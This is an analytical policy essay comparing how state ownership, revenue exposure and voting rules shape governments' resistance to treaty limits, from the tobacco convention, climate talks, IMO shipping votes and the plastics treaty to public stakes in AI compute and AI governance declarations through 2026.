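*Health treaty dilution* (Assunta and Chapman, 2006) found that Japan pressed for optional wording in the negotiations that left each government free to decide how much to do. The final text contains many optional provisions. It prohibits misleading descriptions of cigarettes, for instance, but says only that these "may include" terms such as "light" and "mild". Japan Tobacco's leading brand was called Mild Seven. Warnings "should" cover at least half of the main faces of a pack, but the binding minimum is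 30%.

This was substantive obstruction, or at least very hard bargaining, and it resembles Saudi Arabia's work on the Paris text. Japan's conduct is the best evidence in this section for the ownership explanation, because the government defended its company even though tobacco brings in only about 2% of tax revenue. The evidence is imperfect, since the United States and Germany also resisted strong provisions, and their tobacco industries were private.

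Both owners then joined the convention, Japan in 2004 and China in 2005. The United States signed it in 2004 but has never ratified it. Indonesia took part in the negotiations but did not sign, and was still outside the convention two decades after it took effect. Private companies dominate Indonesia's cigarette industry. Tobacco taxes have recently supplied about 8% of Indonesia's state revenue, compared with about 7% from tobacco taxes and profits in China.

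China and Indonesia therefore offer roughly the comparison that oil cannot, because they have similar exposure to tobacco but opposite ownership. China, which owns its cigarette industry, ratified the WHO's tobacco control treaty, while Indonesia, which taxes private cigarette makers, did not. This is the reverse of what we would expect if ownership made states resist limits, though one pair of countries cannot settle the matter. Indonesia's cigarette makers are powerful lobbyists, and China may have valued its standing in the WHO after the SARS epidemic of 2003.

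China's conflict of interest also continued after ratification. For about a decade, the industry ministry, which supervises the tobacco monopoly, led the group of ministries responsible for carrying out the convention. Chinese packs carried text warnings at around the minimum size and no pictures of disease. At a 2008 meeting of the parties, Chinese delegates argued against putting such pictures on packs that showed famous Chinese landmarks. An owner can weaken a treaty after joining it, and counting ratifications would not reveal this.

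Researchers disagree about whether state ownership makes tobacco control harder. Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016) review the case for seeing it as a "fundamental conflict of interest" and the case for seeing it as a "tremendous opportunity". *A review of the impacts of tobacco industry privatisation* (Gilmore, Fooks and McKee, 2011) found that selling state companies tended to undermine tobacco control. The new private owners advertised more, cut prices and lobbied aggressively against controls, and smoking increased. A public stake may therefore lead to less obstruction than private ownership would, even if it leads to some.

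China's cigarette taxes suggest that state ownership alone doesn't determine whether a government will limit an industry's sales. The state owned the whole industry when it raised the taxes in 2009 and again in 2015. In 2009, the state monopoly absorbed the increase and shop prices barely moved, so smokers had little reason to buy less. In 2015, the government had the monopoly pass the increase on, and cigarette sales fell.

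## What changed when the voting rule or the forum changed

Consensus rules make it easy for a government to resist a limit, whatever its reason. If the power to block explained most of what Saudi Arabia and Russia have done, both should have achieved less where a chair was willing to overrule them or a majority could outvote them. Chairs have overruled objectors in the climate talks several times, and governments have negotiated over ships, plastics and refrigerants in other forums, some of which allow voting.

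### Chairs who overruled objectors

Governments negotiated the UNFCCC under ordinary UN procedures, which allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but they never held one. Depledge recounts that when the chair declared the Convention adopted in 1992, a handful of delegations, mostly from OPEC countries plus Malaysia, were waving their nameplates to object. At COP1 in Berlin, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, similarly brought down the gavel on the decision to launch the Kyoto negotiations while a group of OPEC members objected, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Challenges Consensus Rule at Heart of UN Climate Talks* (2013).

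The exporters stayed in the talks after both rulings. Between the two, they fought to require consensus for any later protocol, which would have made it harder for a chair to overrule them again.

In Cancún in 2010 the objector was Bolivia, which considered the agreement far too weak. According to plenary notes published by the Green Party of Canada, its delegate argued that the conference could only "take note" of the text, and that even the president in Copenhagen had not dared to gavel a decision through. Other delegates gave the agreement several standing ovations. Vihma (2011) wrote in *A climate of consensus* that the decision stretched the concept of consensus further than any earlier one in the climate talks.

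Better Climate Governance (2021) argues in a policy brief that ignoring an objection is disrespectful, conflicts with UN values and makes the process unpredictable. It warns that parties may then feel less bound by the agreement, lose faith in the talks or obstruct them later. Rietig (2023), in *Unanimity or standing aside*, also concludes that chairs who declare consensus over objections make the process less predictable.

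Russia's blockade in Bonn, after the ruling against it in Doha, is the clearest example of later obstruction. There is weaker evidence that parties felt less bound by the decisions, since Bolivia stayed in the talks and governments set up the climate fund they had agreed on in Cancún.

Chairs also choose whom to overrule. The post-1995 cases Depledge lists involved Bolivia, Russia and Nicaragua, none of them an OPEC member. In Nicaragua's case, the French president of the Paris conference ignored its request to speak when he declared the agreement adopted. A chair can ignore a country with few allies more safely than one that speaks for the Arab Group, so this power is least useful against the states that have objected most often.

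### Two votes on shipping emissions

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can decide by vote, although its members usually look for consensus. In April 2025 they voted on the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit emissions per unit of energy from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, describes two targets, an easier one that required a 4% cut in 2028 and 30% in 2035, and a stricter one that started at 17% and rose to 43%. Ships would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the easier target and $100 for each tonne between the two targets.

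Saudi Arabia called the vote and lost. Russia and the UAE also voted against the framework, while China, India, Brazil and the EU supported it. In the climate talks, objections from these three exporters and 13 other countries would almost certainly have stopped the decision, so the vote is good evidence that the voting rule matters.

But the search for consensus had already weakened the text. More than 60 countries had supported a levy on every tonne of emissions, and one analysis found that they probably had enough votes to pass it. They dropped it because they wanted broader agreement and thought its opponents would not change their position.

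Members still had to adopt the framework formally, and they met in October to do so. A week before the vote, the United States threatened countries that supported the framework with port bans, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials, according to The Jakarta Post's *US threatens visa restrictions, sanctions against nations backing shipping emissions plan* (2025). Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the session for a year. The October figures come from Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*:

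| | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Approve the framework | Postpone its adoption for a year |
| In favour | 63 | 57 |
| Against | 16 | 49 |
| Abstained | 25 | 21 |
| Result for Saudi Arabia | Lost | Won |

Another eight countries did not attend in October. China, which had voted for the framework in April, supported the delay. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that other countries also changed sides.

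American pressure probably swayed some states, but it cannot fully explain the result. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained although the EU opposed the delay. Singapore, whose compromise proposal had formed the basis of the framework, told the meeting that the IMO needed more time. China had originally wanted a weaker system and may have welcomed another year. A vote to postpone was also easier to defend than a vote to reject, though Brazil argued that postponement amounted to rejection because every date in the framework would need revising.

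The voting rule favoured delay. Adjournment needed a simple majority, or 54 of the 106 votes cast, while adoption needed two-thirds, or 71 votes on the same turnout. That meant 36 opponents could have defeated adoption. Only 49 countries voted against the delay, so supporters might have lost the vote on adoption too, and an outright defeat could have been worse for them than a postponement.

Winning that vote might still not have been enough, because states with more than half of the world's registered shipping tonnage can overturn an IMO vote by objecting in writing afterwards, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Shipowners register much of the world's fleet in a few countries, such as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which gives those countries far more influence than their single votes suggest. The United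 States and Saudi Arabia had also proposed replacing the usual procedure with "explicit" adoption. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that this would have added hurdles to bringing the framework into force.

Majority voting therefore changed Saudi Arabia's methods more than its aims. Saudi Arabia could no longer stop a decision with a few allies, so it looked for a majority, and found one once the United States was working for the same result. As in Katowice, state ownership does not explain why the two governments were on the same side.

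### What the extra year produced

The talks seemed to recover at first. Nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework at a session in April and May 2026, and members set up a working group to resolve their differences, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026). Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the framework emerged from the September round largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it.

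On 4 December the committee ended two weeks of meetings without adopting anything, and the extraordinary session did not resume that day as planned. Members agreed only on a three-page outline for a new legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes several ways the outline is weaker than the framework. The outline starts with one target instead of two, and leaves open both the numbers and the date when a second would appear. It also takes up an idea from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, which would let shipping companies invest in decarbonisation projects instead of paying into a common fund. The companies could earn a return on those investments, so they might even profit from missing a target.

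The new rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030 instead of 2028. Researchers at University College London had estimated that the original framework would raise $11–12 billion a year for the fund in its first three years. A two-year delay would therefore cost the fund roughly $22–24 billion, even if the final rules were as strong as the original.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote by arguing that forcing a decision could make it harder to write the guidelines and verification rules the system would need (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This argument is serious because countries that register ships would have to enforce the rules, and a resentful minority could do so badly. But avoiding a vote for this reason also gives opponents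 some of the benefits of a veto they don't formally have.

It is unclear whether supporters would have won a vote. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the delay to a handful of countries and says most supported the core of the framework. Similar claims would have sounded plausible before October 2025, when 57 countries voted for delay. American threats had also continued. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting states, and that some large flag states joined the opposition.

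Members plan to discuss the new text in April 2027 and could adopt rules that October. These talks will test Saudi Arabia's intentions better than either vote did, because it has now won a place in the outline for its own proposal. If it accepts rules that contain the investment option, its conduct will look like hard bargaining. If it raises new objections, obstruction will be the more likely explanation.

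### The plastics treaty

Governments began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022 and gave themselves two years to finish it. Nearly all plastic comes from oil and gas, and exporters expect petrochemicals to support demand for oil as cars switch to electricity. Saudi Aramco owns most of SABIC, one of the world's largest chemical companies.

The plastics talks repeated the climate talks' early history. At a 2023 session in Paris, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other countries objected to a draft rule that would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Delegates spent about two of their five days on the dispute without resolving it, so they have continued by consensus.

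Negotiators missed the deadline for a plastics treaty in South Korea at the end of 2024, and a further session in Geneva in August 2025 also ended without one (PINA, *Historic missed opportunity, plastic treaty talks end in Geneva with no deal*, 2025). About 100 countries wanted the treaty to address the growth of plastic production. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers wanted it to deal mainly with waste, and the United States also rejected production limits. The chair's first compromise draft in Geneva left out production limits, and the countries that wanted them rejected it. A revised draft did not bring agreement either.

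The talks have a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile, who has met privately with heads of delegation during 2026. Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* reports that some supporters of a strong treaty complained that the private meetings excluded them. In October Cordano said a deal was possible at the next session, in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026).

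Cordano has since written a guide for negotiators that delegates plan to discuss in the second week of December. It includes optional language that would exclude plastic production, or just the level of production, from the treaty's scope, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. It also states that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Cordano says this phrase does not cover plastic products, but a government that wanted to protect its chemical plants could easily argue otherwise. An environmental campaigner told the Associated Press that the guide "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". But the guide also contains options the plastics industry opposes, including one to phase out products with harmful chemicals.

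If delegates accept the exclusion as a starting point, countries that want production limits will have to object to the text in Nairobi, as the EU did in Antalya. The plastics talks have no COP presidency and a different history, but the sides and the method are similar to those in the climate talks. Both sets of talks require consensus and threaten oil and gas sales, so comparing them does not separate the effects of these two factors. A treaty on refrigerants comes closer to doing so.

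### Later deadlines for hot countries

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, are coolants used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. From 2009, some governments proposed limiting them under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. For several years, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other Gulf states opposed even opening formal negotiations, arguing that the alternatives did not work well enough in extreme heat.

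Governments agreed on limits in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Each group of countries has its own schedule, measured against its own baseline:

| Group | First limit | Final reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| The Gulf states, India, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

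Countries can also claim an exemption for certain kinds of air conditioner if they average at least two months a year with a mean peak temperature above 35°C. An existing fund, paid for by developed countries, helps developing countries cover the cost of switching.

The Montreal Protocol allows parties to adopt amendments by a two-thirds vote, but in practice they decide by consensus, as they did in Kigali. So Saudi Arabia could have kept blocking the amendment, at least for a while, but it didn't. By the standard used here for the climate talks, this was hard bargaining, because Saudi Arabia had named a specific problem and settled once it had more time, an exemption and financial help.

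The most likely reason is that Gulf states use a lot of HFCs but earn very little from them. A limit would make air conditioning more expensive without threatening the budget. This supports the exposure explanation, since the same government, with the same national oil company and practical ability to block, behaved differently when little of its income was at risk. The possibility of a vote may also have helped, and so may the American government, which made the amendment a diplomatic priority.

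A similar bargain would do less to protect Saudi Arabia's oil income, because a later deadline protects a country's own use of a product, and Saudi Arabia's main loss would come from its customers using less. To protect that income, governments would have to give the importers later deadlines, which would defeat much of the treaty's purpose.

### Coalitions without the largest producers

Governments that cannot get a decision from the COP can act together outside it. At COP26, Denmark and Costa Rica launched the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, whose full members promise to stop issuing licences for new exploration and to set an end date for production. Denmark had already set its end date at 2050. Costa Rica produces no oil, and most of the other members produce little or none. New Zealand, an associate member when the alliance began, has since repealed its ban on new offshore exploration.

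The largest producers have preferred a forum that addresses emissions rather than how much they produce. In 2021 Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Norway, Canada and the United States, which together accounted for about 40% of the world's oil and gas production, formed the Net-Zero Producers Forum to work on methane leaks, carbon capture and similar measures.

In April 2026, Colombia and the Netherlands co-hosted a conference that was meant to let willing governments plan an exit from fossil fuels without giving unwilling ones a veto. Colombia was the most valuable kind of participant because it had oil income to lose. When it left the resulting coalition within seven months of the conference, the other members had much less evidence that a producer could keep a promise to exit fossil fuels.

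A coalition of small producers has limited effect on the oil market. Suppose its members leave a million barrels a day in the ground. The price rises a little, customers use less, and producers outside the coalition pump more. If customers and outside producers respond equally strongly to the price, world consumption falls by only half a million barrels a day. Saudi Arabia would gain from the higher price. It has exported roughly six million barrels a day in recent years, so each extra dollar per barrel would bring it about $2.2 billion a year. It therefore has little reason to oppose such a coalition.

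Importers could do more without the exporters' consent. If the EU and other large buyers used less oil, exporters would sell less of it, and at a lower price. Buyers could cut their use through domestic policy, and a joint roadmap might help them coordinate. Such a coalition threatens oil income, which may be why exporters have spent so much effort on response measures and on keeping trade restrictions under discussion.

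Coalitions may also build support for a later COP decision. The Colombian conference took place between the Belém and Antalya COPs, and more countries reportedly signed the Antalya letter than had backed the roadmap in Belém. But the signatories apparently asked for less, so support for the same proposal may not have grown.

Bringing such work back into the formal talks is difficult. Chatterjee and Kung report that some developing countries told the COP31 presidency they could not join a consensus on any cover decision that included voluntary initiatives, such as Brazil's roadmap. One negotiator suggested that the presidency could issue a declaration in its own name instead, which would let the willing countries continue without committing anyone else.

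### Proposals to change how the COP decides

In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed getting around the deadlock over rule 42 by writing a voting rule into the Convention itself, since amendments can pass with a three-quarters majority. Because such amendments need ratification, the voting rule might have bound some countries and not others. The proposal never attracted enough support, and the parties have not discussed it since 2018.

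The parties to the Convention are 197 countries and the EU, which has no vote in addition to those of its members. If all 197 countries voted, the voting rules that parties have considered would work as follows.

| Majority required | Votes needed to adopt | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 132 | 66 |
| Three-quarters | 148 | 50 |
| Seven-eighths | 173 | 25 |

If every country had voted at Belém, the 39 countries in the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries could have blocked a decision only under the seven-eighths rule, which parties considered in 1996. But the 80 or so supporters of the roadmap would have been far short of the 132 votes needed for two-thirds. Abstentions would have lowered that number, because only votes for and against count. If those 39 had voted against and every other country had abstained, 80 votes would have been just enough. The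 result would have depended on the countries that had taken no clear position, many of them poor and open to pressure from both sides, which the shipping vote suggests can be effective.

If every country that signed the letter had also voted for the text in Antalya, it would have received about 130 votes, very close to two-thirds even if no country had abstained. Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 countries that did not support the EU's demand, and by that count a vote would have failed under any of these rules.

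The threat of a vote can also lead parties to agree. In 2012 they could not agree on who should chair the group that would negotiate the Paris Agreement. A South African ambassador threatened to call a vote, and the parties settled on co-chairs before one was held. The draft rules clearly allow voting on procedural questions like this one. A cover decision is not procedural, so chairs could not make the same threat over it.

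A more modest proposal, recommended in Better Climate Governance, would let a party "stand aside", recording its disagreement without preventing the others from going ahead. This resembles the formula that ministers used in Geneva in 1996, and chairs would not have to pretend they hadn't seen a raised nameplate. But because a party has to agree to stand aside, the option would help a government that wanted to register a complaint but would not stop one determined to keep two words out of the text.

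According to Chatterjee and Kung, one developing country at COP31 asked the presidency to stop producing cover decisions altogether. This would have removed the main occasion for the dispute and let negotiators concentrate on the subjects they are required to decide, but countries that wanted to name fossil fuels would have lost their most prominent opportunity to do so.

Petri and Karlas (2025), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, examined 109 conference reports, 57 speeches and submissions, and several interviews to see which reforms were realistic. They thought parties might agree to shorten agendas and give poorer delegations more help, but considered majority voting highly unlikely. The consensus requirement is the biggest obstacle, because the governments that benefit from it can refuse to change it.

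The parties still have an agenda item on how they make decisions, which they added after Russia's protest in Bonn. In Antalya they again failed to agree on it, so under the draft rules it automatically carried over to the next session. In 2024, Depledge had already described the yearly consultations on it as a formality.

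## Public stakes in AI compute and what their holders have done so far

No government is negotiating a treaty on limits to frontier AI yet, so there is only indirect evidence of how the owners of AI compute would behave in such talks. In September 2026 Darren Jones, a former British minister, was still asking the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD for a new multinational treaty, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

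The closest existing agreement is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to the Berlin think tank GPPi, it requires ratifying states to make sure AI respects human rights and democratic values. It does not cap the training or use of the most capable models. Javadi points out in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* that the convention exempts AI used for national security and contains a get-out clause.

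Most other international agreements on AI are voluntary. A government can sign one without giving anything up, so signing is weak evidence that it would accept a binding limit. Refusing to sign is somewhat more informative, because signing would have required almost nothing of the government.

### What six governments hold

| Government | Form of the public stake | Representative holding | Earning or spending | Latest position on binding limits |
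|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minority shareholdings | About 10% of the chipmaker Intel | Large gain on paper | Rejects international regulation |
| China | State investment funds | National chip fund, whose third phase has capital of 344 billion yuan | Mainly spending | Open to oversight within the UN; has not endorsed a specific cap |
| Saudi Arabia | Company set up by the sovereign wealth fund | Humain, which builds data centres and models | Mainly spending | No clear public position |
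| UAE | State-backed funds and companies | MGX, an AI investment company founded by the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 | Spending, with gains on paper | No clear public position |
| European Union | Public money for shared computing centres | Planned "gigafactories", with a €20 billion fund | Spending | Has binding rules at home |
| United Kingdom | Publicly funded supercomputers | Isambard-AI in Bristol | Spending | Wants an international agreement on human control, in an unspecified legal form |

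The American holding is the best documented. The US government acquired 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion on 22 August 2025, according to Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* says the government paid with grant money left over from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip manufacturing, and became Intel's largest shareholder. By July 2026 the stake was worth about $42 billion, according to CFi.CN's *美国政府267亿投30家公司 英特尔持股已值420亿* (2026) ("US government invests $26.7 billion in 30 companies, Intel stake now worth $42 billion").

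The US government has gained about $33 billion on its Intel stake, but the whole stake is worth less than 1% of annual federal revenue, which is roughly $5.2 trillion. Intel also earns much of its money from processors for ordinary computers, which limits on frontier AI would not restrict. According to CFi.CN, the government has no seat on Intel's board and must usually vote with it. The stake therefore exposes very little federal revenue to such limits and gives the government little control over the company.

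The Intel deal is one of many. Hillman (2026), in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion since January 2025, including several in minerals and energy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reports that these holdings do not appear in any budget document and that no watchdog oversees them, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the stakes influence policy.

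The Gulf holdings are closer to frontier AI development. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, so a cap on training would affect its assets more directly than it would affect Intel. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so financial and security motives would be hard to tell apart. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in May 2025. That October, Saudi Aramco agreed in outline to buy a minority stake in Humain, which would make a national oil company part-owner of an AI company.

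Most of the six are still paying to build data centres. A limit on AI compute could mean those data centres earn less than expected, but it would not cut into current income the way a climate treaty does for an oil exporter.

### Declarations in Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

All six signed the declaration of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The declaration warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

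Holders of public stakes in AI compute divided in Paris in February 2025 over a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The EU and more than 60 countries, including China, India and Brazil, endorsed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes both refusals to those two adjectives. The British government said instead that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. If that was its real reason, Britain refused because the statement did too little, which is nearly the opposite of resisting limits.

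A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed another voluntary declaration. The United States had refused one declaration six months before it bought a stake in Intel and endorsed another six months after. The New Delhi declaration focused on spreading the benefits of AI, so the American endorsement does not show a new willingness to accept limits, but the sequence does not suggest that the purchase made the government less cooperative.

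### Russia, Iran and votes at the United Nations

The clearest obstruction in AI talks so far came from Russia and Iran, during negotiations on an AI ethics recommendation at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Natorski (2024), in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, describes intense negotiations over every detail of the text. During later work on the text, Natorski reports, Russia and Iran consistently tried to obstruct the talks and defended each state's right to regulate AI in its own way. All of UNESCO's members still adopted the recommendation in November 2021.

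Russia did have a public stake, since the state controls Sberbank, a bank that is also one of the country's leading AI developers. But the recommendation was not binding and threatened neither Sberbank's income nor Iran's much smaller AI industry. Both countries cited sovereignty, which explains their conduct better. In September 2024, Russia, Iran and four other states tried and failed at the last minute to stop the UN General Assembly from adopting a wider agreement that included AI.

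The General Assembly can decide by majority vote, so objectors have to make their opposition public but cannot block a decision. The table gives three votes that Natorski lists and one from the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

| Subject and date | For, against, abstaining | Against | Abstentions among the six |
|---|---|---|---|
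| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Saudi Arabia, UAE |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Saudi Arabia |
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159, 2, 5 | North Korea, Russia | Saudi Arabia |
| Members of the AI science panel, February 2026 | 117, 2, 2 | Paraguay, United States | None |

Saudi Arabia abstained in all three votes on weapons and military uses. The other abstentions suggest that security mattered more than protecting an investment. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained on autonomous weapons in December 2024. They all have reason to fear Russia and may not want to give up a weapon they could need. In any case, none of the resolutions limited frontier models.

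The science panel resembles the IPCC, though its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and governments do not edit its reports line by line. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, along with an annual dialogue on AI governance. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* reports that the resolution passed without a vote after months of intense negotiations.

The United States asked for a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP (2026). Saudi Arabia and the UAE neither voted against the appointments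 nor abstained, but this alone does not show that they supported the panel, because they may have been among the 72 of the Assembly's 193 members that did not vote.

The United States objected openly, but its objection caused no delay. That is hard to call obstruction in the sense used for the climate talks, though under a consensus rule the same objection might have kept the panel from starting.

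Ukraine abstained, objecting that the expert Russia had nominated helped to manage a leading state-owned bank and warning of a conflict of interest. The objection recalls the presence of oil officials in Saudi climate delegations. This was the only time in the debate that a government raised another state's public holding, and Ukraine questioned only the expert's independence, without suggesting that the bank had shaped Russia's policy.

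### The United States and China in 2026

The American position became more explicit in 2026. At a meeting in Washington in June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" and argued that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body, but the United States did not join them (Hallas, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, 2026).

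On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Gold argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) that this set Trump apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping. China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

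The Trump administration has accepted some narrower arrangements. After a summit in Washington that month, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump then announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for carrying it out. The companies are to hire outside auditors to check the safety of their models by the end of the month, according to InfoQuest's *รัฐบาลทรัมป์ถกบิ๊กเทค ขีดเส้นคุมเข้มความปลอดภัย AI* (2026) ("Trump government meets big tech, sets deadlines for AI safety").

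Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on basic safety measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account, saying the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

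That would limit how the two armed forces use AI, if they keep to it, but would not restrict what companies train or sell. Both governments seem willing to discuss accidents and weapons. They disagree about whether an international body should have any say over the industry.

### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he calls on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

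- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are mostly conditions on developers. The statement does not propose a cap on training or specify whether the compact would be binding. A strict reading of the first guardrail could still rule out some systems, because developers would have to stop if they could not show that they were able to step in.

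No other government appears to have responded formally in the first five days. They had already heard the idea in September, when Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the United States would resist anything resembling global regulation, though openness about incidents is close to what it has already discussed with China.

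Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, so the first reactions may come at the summit. Five of the six governments in the table of holdings, all but the UAE, are G20 members. The group works by consensus, so the talks on the compact could show whether any of the five would hold up a text that the others accept.

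### Whether resistance followed investment

If owning AI compute made governments resist limits, resistance should begin or grow after they invest. The table leaves out China, whose chip fund dates from 2014, before any of these talks.

| Government | Before the holding | Holding | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused the Paris statement, February 2025 | Intel, August 2025 | Endorsed the New Delhi declaration, voted against the science panel's members and rejected international regulation, 2026 |
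| Saudi Arabia | Abstained on autonomous weapons and military AI, 2023 and 2024 | Humain, May 2025 | Did not oppose the panel's members, February 2026 |
| UAE | Abstained on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | MGX, March 2024 | No longer among those abstaining, December 2024 |
| European Union | Adopted the AI Act, 2024 | Gigafactory plan, February 2025 | Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's rules, November 2025 |
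| United Kingdom | Refused the Paris statement, February 2025 | Isambard-AI opened, July 2025 | Proposed the Manchester Compact, November 2026 |

Only the EU clearly moved in the predicted direction, and it is weak evidence for the prediction because private companies had lobbied for the delay, the delay mainly affected rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and the EU kept its rules for the most capable models. Britain moved in the opposite direction, towards an international agreement, while spending more on compute.

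The American case is mixed. Four days after the Intel deal in August 2025, the government let the UN resolution creating the panel pass without a vote, but less than six months later it voted against the panel's members. American resistance predates the investment. The refusal in Paris came before the Intel deal, and the United States was already wary of binding rules under President Biden, when the government held no Intel shares. Natorski reports that the United States insisted on holding the most sensitive stage of the Council of Europe talks behind closed doors because it did not want governments' positions made public.

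Trump's interest in public holdings also predates the August 2025 Intel deal. According to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, he ordered plans for an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, the same month as the Paris summit. The order was not about AI, and nothing connects it to the refusal in Paris, but it makes August 2025 only an approximate starting date. The other dates are approximate too, because governments plan such investments years ahead and the UAE had backed G42 long before MGX existed.

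### Rivalry, security and ideology

Trump has cited rivalry with China as a reason not to slow AI down. According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said that people who wanted to slow it down would "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". He said of cooperation with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Rivalry also fits China's position, since the country that is behind has less to lose from a rule that slows the leader.

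American chip policy also suggests that the government does not care mainly about the industry's income. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent, even though China is a large customer. This evidence is limited because Nvidia, the main seller of such chips, is not one of the government's large holdings.

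Ideology explains the change in US policy on international AI agreements between Biden and Trump better than rivalry with China does. Biden's government also restricted chip sales to China, yet it signed the Bletchley declaration, sponsored a UN resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and signed the Council of Europe convention that September. The rivalry already existed when Trump's government took office and, within a month, refused to sign the Paris statement.

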